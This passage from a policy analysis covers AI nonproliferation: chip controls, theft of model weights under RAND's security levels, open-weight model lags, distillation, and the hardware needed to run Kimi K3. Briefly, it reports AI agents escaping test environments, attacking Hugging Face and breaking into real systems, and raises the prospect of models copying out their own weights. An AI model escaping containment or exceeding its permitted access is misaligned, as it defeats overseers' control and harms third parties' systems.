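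Others think access to chips can be restricted well enough for controls to work. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that AI's physical infrastructure may be easier to regulate than that of nuclear weapons, because single companies supply some of the essential equipment. Scher considers chips and data centres the only input to AI with a notable physical footprint. Baker, one of the scholars in Hatz's review, thinks checking compliance could become no harder than the nuclear tasks inspectors already manage, if governments concentrate on chips and prepare the methods early. Hatz reports that even supporters of the comparison concede that chips are harder to detect than nuclear material, because they are not radioactive, and that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

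Part of the disagreement is about quantity. The IAEA assumes that 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium may be enough for a bomb, and outsiders have great difficulty getting even that much. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before American authorities broke it up. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. The largest training clusters use far more, but 5,000 chips could run a hundred copies of a model that needs fifty. Controls can therefore keep outsiders from getting enough chips to train a frontier model, but are much less able to keep them from getting enough to run one.

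Denying a country chips also blocks more civilian uses than denying it bomb material. A country can have nuclear power without enriching uranium itself, and Klyman and Piliero point out that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that aim to keep civil programmes from contributing to weapons. They see no such separation between civil and weapons uses in AI, where a system that helps to design drugs could also help to design a neurotoxin. They still think governments can limit who trains the best models, but expect preventing the spread of those models afterwards to be "next to impossible".

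### What a nonproliferation regime for AI would need

Emery-Xu and colleagues propose a regime they call NPT+, in which a small club of states would keep the most advanced AI, agree on norms for using it, and compensate other states, perhaps with structured access to the models. They think this is easier to set up than most alternatives, because powerful states tend to like rules that protect their lead, while verified limits on the great powers have no clear precedent. Tracking goods across borders is also less intrusive than inspecting what a country does at home. Cheating would matter less too, because the tenth state to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first.

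They expect such a regime to weaken over time. Excluded countries resent the economic cost, and firms inside the club want to sell to them. These pressures grow when the danger seems to recede. After the Cold War, for example, the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, the West's strict system of export controls. Great powers also tend to overlook violations by their friends, or stop maintaining the security guarantees and threats that make other countries comply. Monitoring is also difficult, and probably harder for AI than for nuclear technology, except perhaps for chips.

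Nobody knows yet whether NPT+ would be worth the trouble. That depends partly on whether countries can enjoy the benefits of AI without receiving the technology or its riskiest inputs. If a modern economy needs the same chips as advanced AI, few governments will accept being denied them. It also depends on whether the temptation to take risks eventually fades. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their arsenals because, once each was sure it could retaliate, another warhead added little. AI developers might similarly settle for systems they know how to control. But if a riskier system always offers a worthwhile advantage, a club only reduces the number of actors taking the risk.

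Emery-Xu and colleagues consider nonproliferation a necessary part of any regime if AI leads to weapons of mass destruction against which there is no defence, especially if small groups could use them. But one escaped copy of a model could also do the most harm under those conditions.

They concede that states may be unable to keep advanced AI within the club, because running a system takes far less infrastructure than creating it. In that case, they write, an NPT-style regime can succeed only with either extensive monitoring and verification or extremely tight control of the physical infrastructure. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on the plants that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, but a copied model needs no comparable plant.

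## How easily can a finished model be stolen?

A company cannot lock its model's weights away for years, as an army can with a warhead, and still sell the use of the model. A model can answer questions only while working chips hold its weights in memory, so copies exist wherever the model is in use, and a thief needs to steal only one.

### Where the copies are

Training already leaves many copies on the cluster. Once the model is finished, researchers load copies to test and fine-tune it, and other employees use it in their own work. Running the model for customers takes the most copies. If one copy needs fifty chips, a service running on 100,000 chips holds about 2,000 copies, often in a cloud company's buildings. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND considers five settings in which a developer may have to protect weights: training, research, internal use, public service, and installations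 at other organisations.

Weights are still easier to guard than most of a developer's secrets, because an engineer can memorise a model's design but not a terabyte of weights. RAND adds that most uses of a model don't require free access to the weights. People only need to send the model questions and get answers, so the developer can keep the file behind a narrow software interface that makes copying hard.

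Because the file is large, limiting outgoing traffic can also give defenders time to notice a theft. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second can move a terabyte in about 13 minutes. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at one megabyte a second, the same transfer takes more than eleven days. But the cap has to be high enough to serve customers. A service that sends out a thousand answers a second, at four kilobytes each, needs four megabytes a second, and a thief who could use all of that capacity would copy the terabyte in about three days.

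### How weights could get out

RAND lists 38 methods of theft in nine categories, and attackers have used the vast majority of them against real targets of some kind. Outsiders can break in through software flaws or with an employee's login. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed.

Insiders already have a login, and one may steal a model out of greed or resentment. A foreign intelligence service may also bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own candidate hired. RAND's interviewees generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, though they disagreed about much else.

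Suppliers are hard to keep track of. A developer depends on other companies for chips, software and data-labelling staff, and may also have to trust whoever owns the data centre. Some large cloud companies, including Google and Microsoft, build their own models, so a developer that rents from one of them depends on a competitor's employees and security as well as its own.

A newer worry is that a model could copy its own weights out. Companies increasingly let models work as agents, which write and run code with little supervision. RAND's list from 2024 has no category for an agent that takes its own weights. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI models got out of an internal test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers three cases in which Anthropic models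 broke into real computer systems after a mistake in another company's test environment gave them internet access.

Nobody has reported that any weights left the developers' machines in these incidents. To escape permanently, a model would have to access its own weights, move a very large file past the monitoring and find somewhere to run it. But the incidents show that models can act well outside the limits their developers intended, and a human thief might find such a model useful.

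### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It asked them how likely each of five classes of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. It then defined five levels of security, one for each class.

| Level | Attacks it should probably stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and hackers who try the same trick on everybody |
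| 2 | Moderate professional efforts, or attacks with no particular target | Individual professionals, and skilled groups on low-priority jobs |
| 3 | Serious attempts by criminals or insiders | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Many intelligence agencies, and state-sponsored groups able to run over a hundred such operations a year |
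| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The best state services when they commit their strongest teams to one target |

A company gets much of level 1 from modern cloud services and sensible password rules. At level 2, it keeps the weights on servers, never on laptops, and tracks the copies. At level 3, it assumes the attacker may already be inside, so it gives fewer people access, requires more than one person to approve sensitive operations, and adds a second, independent layer of protection. At level 4, it isolates the storage and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave.

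RAND was pessimistic about defending against the most capable states. These states seldom run operations of the highest priority, but when they do, they can tailor their methods to a single company. They also reuse tools they have already paid for, so a break-in costs them far less than it would cost a newcomer. Several American intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security. The experts disagreed more about what states can do than about what criminals can do, and RAND warned that its estimates might be too low because the best methods are secret. It concluded that if models improved quickly, companies would have to invest far more than they were on course to in order to secure them adequately.

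### What level have developers reached?

Outside assessments were still harsh a year later. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) compares the leading laboratories' security to Swiss cheese and cites a report in which the consultancy Gladstone AI found weaknesses at every level of model development.

The Financial Times reported the most recent assessment in December 2026, which put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3, according to the Reuters account in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The rating comes from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it. However, Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said on the record that they were "not even fully" at level 3 (Mehta, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*,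 2026). Neither company disputes the rating in the replies that ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) summarises. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment, and OpenAI said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

Anthropic had conceded much of this in August. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic designed its protections against criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The company explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and states that can combine several unknown flaws in one attack, and said that no frontier developer can yet withstand those attackers.

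Anthropic calls its protections ASL-3, after a level in its own safety policy. ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's level 3, which covers insiders more broadly. That may be one reason Anthropic falls slightly short of RAND's level. The August report lists ten measures, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten, so outsiders can't tell how well they work.

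These ratings cover only two companies, and others with equally good models may be less secure.

### What has leaked so far

The clearest leak of a leading model came in 2023, when someone posted the weights of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, on an internet forum. Meta had announced LLaMA about a week earlier and shared it with researchers who applied for access. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. RAND cites both episodes and considers at least one of them, arguably both, an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. In both cases, the developer had already given the weights to people outside the company.

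In October 2022, intruders stole model weights from NovelAI, a smaller company that sells story-writing and image-generation services, and its image models soon appeared online.

As of early December 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights from its developer. Gladstone AI believes that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to important property of American laboratories, including weights. But this is a judgement about what Chinese services can do, and Arnold repeats it without citing a specific theft.

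Some incidents that often come up in the same discussions did not involve weights. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* mentions a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messages, which exposed details of how its systems were designed, and a former Google employee whom American prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets. The closest nuclear parallel is A. Q. Khan's theft of centrifuge designs, because someone who steals designs still has to build the model.

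People can also use a hosted model without permission and without stealing its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. An outsider tipped off Anthropic in April 2026, and the company contained the problem within 90 minutes, which it could do because the weights were still on its own servers. For the same reason, it could disrupt the hackers described in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), who had misused its models through its service.

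### Why the lack of reports proves little

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never discover the theft. A developer that does discover it may prefer not to tell its investors, and a government that learns of the theft through its own spies has reason to hide how it knows. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public.

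The lack of any reported theft of a frontier model is good evidence that nobody has stolen one and published it, but almost no evidence about whether a state holds a copy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone initially puts the chance that a frontier model has been stolen at 30 per cent. If the likely thief would post the weights online, and nine in ten such thefts became public, the lack of any report would lower that chance to about 4 per cent. If the likely thief is an intelligence service, and only one in ten of its thefts became public, the chance would fall only to about 28 per cent.

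### The price of better security

Developers know of many measures that would make theft harder. Rosen's list includes cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. Researchers make progress partly by trying things quickly on the latest model, and each of these measures slows this work. Isolating a model is even harder when it serves customers, because it has to be reachable over the internet all day.

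Improving security can delay development. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused part of the training of its unreleased models for several weeks to improve containment. Larger changes take much longer. Arnold points out that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months. If a company began building a level 5 facility today, its models might be several generations more advanced by the time it finished.

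Companies already have good reason to protect what they spent billions on, as those who favour light regulation point out. But a company that slows down alone to improve security will certainly lose ground to its competitors, whereas a theft might never happen, and much of the harm from one would fall on other people. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the laboratories to do a lot more. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and its own security expertise, which a company can't simply buy.

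A company that keeps improving its security may still fall behind. Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent as developers add data centres from providers with uneven security, and as better models attract more sophisticated thieves. It also expects stealing the weights to become more attractive as developers check customers' identities more carefully and make distillation (training another model on a model's answers) harder, because these measures make the legitimate service less useful to a hostile actor.

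Chip controls can have the same effect. The Cipher Brief argues that Chinese companies could use stolen American models to get around the controls, and that the incentive grows as the controls tighten. In the earlier two-route calculation, halving the chance of passing one upstream stage lowered the actor's overall chance of getting a model from 0.34 to 0.32. If the same control led the actor to put more effort into theft, raising the chance of copying from 0.30 to 0.32, the overall chance would return to 0.34.

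### Models that were never released

Deployment rules typically begin to apply when a company offers a model to customers, but a thief can take the model much earlier, as soon as training produces a usable version. Some models never reach customers. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, including Model 2 (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Requiring a licence to sell a model would not guard against the theft of these versions, because the company would never apply for one.

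The Cipher Brief considers internal models the main target for Chinese intelligence. These models may be more capable than anything on the market, and some may speed up AI research itself, like the stolen model in Banerjee's example. Their theft also deprives defenders of time. When a company releases a model, outsiders can test it and prepare for what it can do. A thief who steals the model six months before release has those six months to use an ability that the public may not know exists. Chinese hackers could even know more about an American laboratory's best model than American officials do, so The Cipher Brief wants the government to learn about internal models before anyone steals them.

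### Which thieves can security stop?

Ordinary good practice is enough against nearly all individuals, but criminal and terrorist groups are harder to stop. Security at level 3 should defeat most of their attempts, and the two companies with reported ratings are at that level or just short of it. But RAND's estimates are for a single operation. If fifty groups each make one attempt with a 2 per cent chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 per cent. A developer therefore has to detect failed attempts and fix the weaknesses they reveal, so that later attempts face better defences.

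A rule that two people must approve access can stop one disgruntled employee, but it offers much less protection against two who cooperate, or against someone who helps run the security system. Anthropic doesn't claim it can stop sophisticated insiders.

Security can at present only delay theft by the most capable states. If an intelligence service has a 50 per cent chance each year of stealing a developer's best model, it waits two years on average. If better security cut that chance to 10 per cent, the average wait would rise to ten years. That delay is a serious obstacle for a state trying to keep level with the leading developers, because a model it finally steals will often be the only recent one it has. But a state that wants one specific ability may not have to wait for a theft, because another developer may publish a model with that ability first.

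## What do open releases and distillation do to the controls?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can get them without stealing them. Most of China's leading AI companies release their best models this way, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and some American companies publish models too.

Publishing a model's weights gives far more people access than theft does. A thief usually keeps stolen weights secret, but anyone with an internet connection can get published weights on the day of release, including people who could never break into a laboratory. Using published weights is also legal, so a company can build products on the model, hire consultants to adapt it and rent computers to run it. In the earlier two-route calculation, an actor had a 0.3 chance of obtaining a copy. Once a good enough open model exists, that chance is close to 1 for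 every actor, and making models harder to build no longer lowers an actor's total chance of getting one.

Publication is also permanent. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that once developers release a model's weights, they can never withdraw the model or improve its safeguards as people find holes in them. They can still attach a licence, which legitimate companies will follow but ransomware gangs won't. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI required any very large business built on its K2 model to display the model's name (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

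How much damage this does to the controls depends on how good the published models are, and how soon they follow the closed ones.

### How far behind are the open models?

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates the lag of an open model released on date *D* with a score of *S* as *D* − *T*, where *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least *S*.

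Estimates from this subtraction range from two to eight months. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of general ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. It has evaluated two Chinese models, DeepSeek's V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). AISI tested both models on cyber tasks, which involve breaking into computer systems.

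Two measurements are more recent. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's result from October 2026. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises the engineer Sebastian Raschka's count of open models from May 2024 to December 2026.

| Who measured | Open model | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best open models up to October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
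| Epoch AI | The best open models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, in HeadTopics | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | General | About 2 months |

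Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, including some that developers could not have seen, and found V4 Pro level with the eight-month-old GPT-5. On GPQA-Diamond, a published set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A developer can tune its model for a published test, and the answers may end up in the training data. Similarly, GLM-5.2's developer placed it between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but on CAISI's own unpublished test it scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

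The lag also varies with the kind of work. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's set of 70 short cyber tasks and nearly seven months behind in a simulated multi-step attack on a company network. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck in the attack because it knew too little about hacking or because it was poor at carrying out a long plan. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

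The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was released 64 days after the closed model it matched. By 3 December 2026, no better open model had appeared, and that closed model was 93 days old. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model is released, so the average over a year is longer than the lag on release days.

All these estimates count from the date a closed model becomes available outside its developer. If the developer has already used the model internally for three months by then, its lead is three months longer than the estimates show.

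A lag in months also doesn't show how much better the leading model is. CAISI estimates ability with a method from school testing, in which a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

*p* = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI then converts ability into points, so that 200 more points multiply the odds of solving a task by about three. V4 Pro had 800 points and GPT-5.5 had 1,260. On tasks where V4 Pro succeeds half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

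It is unclear whether the lag is now growing. AISI found that it shrank on cyber tasks, from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Barry's later figure comes from a different set of tests, so it doesn't show that the lag has grown again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives a lag of up to nine months, but this is a guess at the effect of new restrictions on Chinese developers. The article also reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 on a popular index, 28 per cent lower than the 65 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Raschka uses an older index from the company that makes the popular one, and holds it fixed so that scores stay comparable. On that index, Kimi scores 337 and Claude 368, which puts Kimi 8 per cent lower.

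### Kimi K3

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, at first offering it only through its own service. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned within hours of the launch that early scores might overstate how reliably the model did real work. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, the deadline it had promised. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison.

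The British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, examined K3 through the hosted service and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights were released. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24, while the leading American models averaged about 76 per cent, according to The Decoder. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, an attack that can run any code on the target, while the best American models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

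The other test used the simulated company network, called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, K3 step 17, and the leading American models between steps 28 and 29. But K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, and the best American models did so in six or seven.

The average is less useful for judging misuse, because an attacker can keep trying. If K3's true success rate is one in ten, 22 independent attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, but one success in ten attempts is too little evidence to establish that rate. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, so repeated attempts with an open model need not be expensive. The simulated network was built with a way through, and it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an attacker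 would probably do worse against a real network.

UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way in. A month earlier, no open model they had tested could do this from start to finish. K3 was well behind the frontier, but this new capability matters to small businesses with poor security.

### How distillation passes on ability

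Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer writes many questions, or has a model write them, and sends them to the teacher through its ordinary service. The developer then throws out the bad answers, for instance by running any code to see if it works, and fine-tunes its own model on the rest.

The mathematics explains why this brings the two models closer together. Suppose the teacher gives answer *y* to question *x* with probability *p*(*y*|*x*), and the student gives it with probability *q*(*y*|*x*). Training adjusts the student to reduce the average of −log *q*(*y*|*x*) over the teacher's answers. For any question, that average equals

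*H*(*p*) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

*H*(*p*) measures how varied the teacher's answers are, which the student can't affect. KL(*p* ‖ *q*) measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and it is zero only when they are the same. Training can therefore reduce the average only by making the student answer more like the teacher. (Throwing out bad answers changes the target slightly, since the student then copies the teacher at its best.)

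In distillation, the student trains on worked examples from the teacher, which the teacher's developer could produce only after paying for research and training. The teacher's weights never leave its servers, and the student's weights may differ in number and arrangement. A million answers of ten kilobytes each come to 10 gigabytes, less than one per cent of the size of K3's weights. Limiting outgoing traffic can slow a thief who wants the weights, but it does little to prevent distillation, because the answers are what the developer sells. The developer instead has to work out which customers are training a competitor.

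Distillation has limits. The student model learns mainly about what its developer thought to ask, and it gets no useful examples where the teacher refuses to answer. The developer still needs a capable student and the chips to train it. Leading developers also hide much of the reasoning behind their models' answers, which Tom's Hardware describes as a further obstacle. Distillation can shorten a developer's lag, but one that relied on it alone would always be following someone else.

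Distillation weakens the case for structured access as a way of containing abilities, because paying customers may copy part of what a model can do even while its weights stay secure. It also turns customer checks into a kind of upstream control, since those checks can slow down the next developer's training.

### Was Kimi K3 distilled?

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier* (2026) quotes the post. *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted 'Covert Industrial Distillation' of Anthropic's Fable* (Park, 2026) reports that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of using advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand to get around export controls.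 Moonshot had not responded, according to the article. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the distillation accusation but argued that the practice was widespread in both countries, in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*.

A government's claim to have information is still an allegation. Account and payment records linking Moonshot to a large, systematic set of questions would be much better evidence, and Anthropic is the company most likely to have them.

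The test results are only weak evidence for the accusation. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so much worse than American models at hacking. This is plausible because the government testers switched off the American models' safeguards, but ordinary customers get versions with the safeguards on. A model trained on the answers customers get would see few good examples of hacking. But K3 might also be weak at hacking because Moonshot had fewer chips or cared more about other things.

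Fable 5 came out in June, little more than a month before K3's launch. That was enough time to fine-tune a nearly finished model on Fable's answers, but hardly enough to train a model of K3's size from scratch. So even if the allegation is true, Moonshot must have got much of K3's ability from its own work, other data or earlier models.

### Did the chip controls fail, or did they produce the lag?

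Chinese companies built K3, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro under American chip controls, and anyone can now download the models. People draw opposite conclusions from this.

Bloomberg Intelligence questions how useful the controls are, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). In September 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the public benchmark LiveBench, 3 per cent below Anthropic's best score of 83.4. Earlier in the year, the best Chinese model had been 15 per cent behind. Bloomberg Intelligence credits the progress to Chinese expertise and to researchers' skill at adapting models to Chinese chips. But a 3 per cent gap on one public test is weak evidence that the two countries are nearly level, since V4 Pro also looked close to the leaders on the tests DeepSeek chose.

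Others hold the opposite view, that the controls are one reason Chinese models keep arriving late. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that China's engineers and cheap electricity can't make up for its shortage of advanced chips and memory. 80,000 Hours puts Chinese models about six and a half months behind and says the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, though the shares Just Security gives imply a ratio of only about five. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because it lacked the capacity to serve them.

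Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's general index in January 2026, close to the 150 that GPT-5 had scored in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 took about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. One can take this as proof that a small fraction of the chips is enough to nearly match GPT-5, or as a sign that having so few chips delayed Moonshot by five and a half months.

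General progress in methods doesn't explain the whole saving. At the rate RAND measured, the compute needed for a given performance would have fallen by a factor of about 1.6 in that time, far less than the factor of eleven. Unusually good engineering, distillation, tests that overstate K2.5's performance, or a wrong estimate for GPT-5 could explain the rest.

The lag is poor evidence of a chip shortage, because American open models trail too. In Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release and Amazon's Ergo was 175, compared with 95 for China's Kimi K3. Export controls on China didn't keep chips from Meta or Amazon. A company's open model may trail because the company is less skilled, or because it prefers to sell its best model.

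Better evidence would come from comparing developers that lost access to chips at different times. Tom's Hardware relays a Reuters report that the developer of GLM postponed releases after the United States tightened the rules on renting chips in other Asian countries. DeepSeek is moving to chips made by Huawei. The controls probably matter if developers that depended on rented American chips fall behind while those with another supply keep pace, and probably don't matter much if neither group falls behind.

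Anthropic also strengthened its defences against distillation at about the same time, in October 2026. If Chinese models now fall further behind, either change could be the cause. To tell which, researchers would have to find developers who lost one kind of access but kept the other, and learn which chips trained each model. If Moonshot did train K3 on American servers in Thailand, the controls failed to keep American hardware from it, and tighter ones might have delayed the model. If it used only Chinese chips, tighter controls would have done little.

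The present evidence favours the view that chips matter, but by months rather than years. In an essay that Qian quotes, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that democracies can slow their own AI development only by as much as their companies lead, so even a lead of months would give them some time to slow down. Qian objects that nobody has said how large a lead would be enough, so there will always be a reason to wait for a bigger one.

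The best open models now come from China, so if chip controls delay Chinese developers by three months, criminal groups and individuals everywhere may also wait three months longer for a good enough model. But a chip shortage may encourage developers to publish their weights. A company without enough chips to serve its customers loses less by letting others host its model, and it might keep the weights private if it had more chips.

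### Should developers publish weights at all?

Defenders of open release usually say that the only risk that should count is what a model adds to what people can already get. If a criminal can learn something from a textbook, a search engine or an earlier open model, a new model that explains it adds little danger. NTIA used this standard, called marginal risk, when it examined open weights in 2024.

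The standard is sensible for a single release, but its results depend on the starting point. It compares the risk after each release with the risk just before it, so a series of small increases can add up to a very large one. K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 through the simulated attack. If the next two models each add six more, the second will reach the level of the leading American models, though no single release will have looked like a great change.

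A company can fairly argue that holding back its own model achieves nothing if a competitor publishes a similar one next month. That argument wouldn't excuse a government that could impose rules on all the competitors, but no government can do that at present, because the leading publishers are in China and the people most worried about them are mostly elsewhere.

Open models also do a lot of good. AISI notes that organisations can run them without sending data to another company, adapt them to particular tasks and rely on them not to change. Some safety research needs access to weights. In July 2026 more than 70 companies signed a letter supporting open models, and Amodei responded publicly. Both sides have money at stake. Companies save money by building on free models, and Axios quotes an observer who thinks American laboratories lobby against open models because they fear competition.

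Hugging Face gave the defenders a practical example that same month when it used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Victims have good reason to want a model they can run on their own machines, because security logs contain passwords and private data. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous abilities, calls this overstated. He points out that ransomware groups can change their tactics in a week, while hospitals can't adapt that quickly.

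The example is a stronger argument for access to capable models than for publishing them. A developer could give vetted defenders special access to a closed model, though the defenders would have to trust the developer with their data and wait for its approval, which is awkward during an attack.

The better argument against release is that it is permanent, and nobody knows everything a model can do on the day its weights come out. Small changes in how people use a model can affect its performance. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a short instruction from its developer about how to set out answers. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Someone may later get more out of a model with better tools, better fine-tuning or far more computing per question. The developer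 of a closed model can then add a filter or withdraw the model. With an open model, the tests done before release set only a lower limit on what people will eventually do with it.

The lag gives defenders a critical period of the kind Pilz and colleagues describe. AISI notes that organisations with access to the best closed models can use this time to prepare. A large software company can repair many of the flaws in its own software in four to seven months. The lag is much less useful to a hospital that has no access to those models or takes a year to replace an old computer.

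## What still limits someone who already holds the weights?

Anyone has been able to download Kimi K3 since 27 July 2026, but few people own a computer that can run it. Mint's *Are open-weight AI models like Kimi available for anyone to use?* predicts that most consumers will never experience its best abilities, because the weights are useless without the computing power for inference. Someone who steals or downloads a finished model doesn't have to train it, but still needs chips to run it, and needs both chips and research skill to build anything better.

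### The chips for one copy

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description that accompanies the weights, the company releases the model's 2.8 trillion parameters in a 4-bit format. There are 8 bits in a byte, so the weights take up

2.8 × 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes

or 1.4 terabytes, the same figure that Business Standard's *Kimi K3's huge size keeps demand strong for AI memory and processors* gives. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and 1,400 ÷ 80 is 17.5, so the holder needs at least 18 of them. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights would fill 2.8 terabytes and need 35 chips. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, because it includes scaling factors and some numbers in a more precise format, which raises the minimum from 18 chips to 20.

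A running model also needs working memory for the text it is reading and writing, and the amount grows with the length of the text and the number of users. *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要？* (Raymond, 2026) estimates that running K3 at a practical speed takes 12 to 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each, and costs 100 to 200 million yen, very roughly $1 million. *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026) puts the minimum at 2 million yuan in its headline, a little under $300,000. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out chips, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving customers.

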